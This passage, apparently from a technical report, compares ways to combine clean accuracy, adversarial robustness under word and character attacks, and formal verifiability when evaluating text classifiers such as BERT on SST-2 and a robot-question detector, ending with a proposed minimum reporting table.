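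| Medical queries, character and word changes | 90 / 0 / 10 | 98 / 0 / 3 |
| Medical queries, Vicuna | 88 / 4 / 8 | 74 / 0 / 26 |

The robot boxes contain about four Vicuna rephrasings each. If each rephrasing had a 20% chance of a wrong label, independently of the others, 59% of the boxes would contain at least one mislabelled rephrasing. This estimate is rough because it rests on 50 rephrasings, but it suggests a far more common problem than an embedding error of 0.4% does. A classifier that passes verification on a box with a mislabelled rephrasing must give that rephrasing the wrong label.

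The annotators' agreement on labels was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on grammar ratings was also limited, at 0.43, partly because only one of them counted typos as grammatical errors.

The cosine-similarity filter removes only some of the doubtful variants. With Sentence-BERT, 67% of the rephrasings of robot questions passed, though the annotators trusted these least. So did 88% of the character variants and 99% of the word variants, including negations. The pass rate also depends on the encoder. With the larger SGPT, 82% of the same rephrasings passed.

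Only 12.5% of the word variants of negative robot sentences passed, compared with about 99% in every other group. This looks like a mistake in the data, because deleting or repeating a word should not make that much difference. One published pair matches "Are you a liar" with "You a chump", so the software may have compared some variants with the wrong originals.

### A joint count for each sentence

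The simplest way to combine accuracy and verification is to measure the share of test sentences that the classifier labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that every point in the box gets the correct label. If the box contains the sentence's own embedding, the proof already implies that the sentence is labelled correctly, so the combined figure is the share of test sentences whose boxes pass. This method requires boxes around the test sentences of every class. Casadio and colleagues measured accuracy on test sentences of both classes but verifiability around positive training sentences, so their results don't give a combined figure.

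A joint count doesn't show why a sentence failed. The classifier may have mislabelled the sentence, the box may contain another point that the classifier mislabels, or the verifier may have run out of time. Shrinking the boxes can also raise the count, which approaches clean accuracy as the boxes become single points. The count therefore has to be reported with the size of the boxes and the share of new sentences they contain.

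### Single scores

Several evaluations of image classifiers merge clean and robust accuracy into one number. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) divides accuracy on altered inputs by clean accuracy, which for an attack equals 1 minus the attack success rate. *ARBiBench* (2023) averages this ratio over several attacks. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses the harmonic mean of clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $A$,

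$$\frac{2CA}{C+A}$$

which is low if either of them is low, and also has a version that weights the two differently.

To show how much the choice of score matters, the table applies four scores to the BERT models that Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained on SST-2, and to a program that always answers "positive" and is about 50% accurate. The worst case is the robust accuracy under one character edit by Charmer or under the word attack TextFooler, whichever is lower. The harmonic mean combines the worst case with clean accuracy. All the scores run from 0 to 100.

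| Model | Average of clean and both robust accuracies | Average ratio of robust to clean accuracy | Harmonic mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.4 | 20.4 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Trained on Charmer | 53.6 | 42.2 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Trained on TextGrad | 43.5 | 30.7 | 36.0 | 23.2 |
| Always "positive" | 50.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The Charmer-trained model is the best of the three BERT models on the first two scores and the worst on the other two. The program that ignores its input beats all three on every score except the plain average. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* warns of this problem with the ratio, and compares models only if their clean accuracies are similar.

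*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) calculates a score from 0 to 100 by subtracting the average of three measures from 100, then converts it into one of five grades, from "Not Robust" to "Very Robust". A score of 60 could therefore come from three measures of 40, or from measures of 0, 20 and 100. One version of the score averages over all the attack methods, and another uses the most effective method for each attack objective.

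None of these scores is standard for text classifiers. A brief search found no published score that combines clean accuracy with results from word attacks, character attacks and proofs, though one may exist.

### The worst case over both kinds of attack

Worst-case accuracy suits a classifier whose attackers can choose their method. It is best counted sentence by sentence, because the lower of the two robust accuracies is only an upper limit on it.

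Combining attacks can lower accuracy further. One image classifier on the *CARBEN* (2022) leaderboard had 85.4% accuracy on clean images, 41.9% and 70.3% under two separate families of attacks, and 21.7% under the full combined attacks. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that robust accuracy also depends heavily on how many image attacks are combined and in what order. The same might be true of text attacks that swap words and then add typos.

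The worst case depends heavily on the attackers' budgets. TextFooler had the looser limits on SST-2, so it determines the worst case for all three BERT models, and the worst case doesn't reflect the large gain from training on Charmer.

### Weighting by the expected attacks

Weights are easier to justify if they are based on how people will use the classifier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm. The SST-2 results let us quantify this trade-off.

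Suppose a share $q$ of messages contains a one-character attack, and an error on an attacked message costs $c$ times as much as an error on an ordinary one. Training on Charmer lowers clean accuracy by 5.2 points and raises robust accuracy under this attack by 36.2 points. It reduces the total cost of errors if

$$36.2\,c\,q > 5.2\,(1-q)$$

If errors on clean and attacked messages are equally harmful, at least 12.6% of messages would have to be attacks for this model to be a better choice than the standard one. If an error on an attacked message is ten times as harmful, 1.4% is enough. For word attacks, the standard model is better at every value of $q$, because this model is slightly less accurate both under TextFooler and on clean text.

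If a report gives only the total weighted score, readers cannot see these assumptions. The share of attacks can also change, as attackers may target a classifier that they have learned how to fool.

### Plotting accuracy against robustness

Plotting each model's clean accuracy against its robust accuracy avoids deciding how to weight the two. A model is a poor choice if another is better on both. The remaining models form what *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) calls the accuracy-robustness Pareto frontier.

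The SST-2 models need two such plots, one for each attack. Under the character attack, the TextGrad-trained model is worse than the standard model on both axes. Under the word attack, the Charmer-trained model is slightly worse than the standard model on both. The program that always answers "positive" stays on the frontier for word attacks, but the plot also shows its clean accuracy of 50%.

Each of these plots uses a fixed attack budget. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* describes the accuracy-perturbation curve, which shows how accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger.

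Neither plot has an axis for verification. A third plot could show verifiability against generalisability, with the tiny cubes and the large box around the whole class at opposite ends.

### A minimum report

Casadio and colleagues recommend that verification papers state how they built their regions and report the volume, generalisability and embedding error of the verified regions. Evaluating a classifier that has to withstand deliberate attacks also requires attack results. If the classifier may decline to answer, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests plotting how clean accuracy falls as the threshold for rejecting inputs changes.

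The table lists a minimum set of measures. The last column gives them for the adversarially trained robot-question classifier with Sentence-BERT embeddings and filtered variants.

| Measure | What to state with it | Robot-question classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, precision and recall | Size of each class, result of a constant classifier, spread over several runs | About 91% accuracy, 85.1% precision, 98.9% recall |
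| Robust accuracy under a word attack | Attack, budget, share of successful attacks that keep the correct label | Not tested |
| Robust accuracy under a character attack | The same, and which characters and positions the attacker may edit | Not tested |
| Share of sentences that survive both | Whether one attacker may combine the methods | Not tested |
| Verifiability | Verifier, time limit, share left undecided, shape and size of the regions, whether they surround training or test sentences | 21.9% with Marabou, positive class only |
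| Share of new sentences inside verified regions | Who or what wrote the sentences, and whether any of them helped to define the regions | 21.7%, but probably not new sentences |
| Embedding error of verified regions | Number and source of the sentences from other classes | 3 of about 744 boxes, from 40,270 variants |
| Human check of the variants | Number of annotators and their agreement | Label correct for 85–88% of character and word changes and 70–78% of rephrasings |
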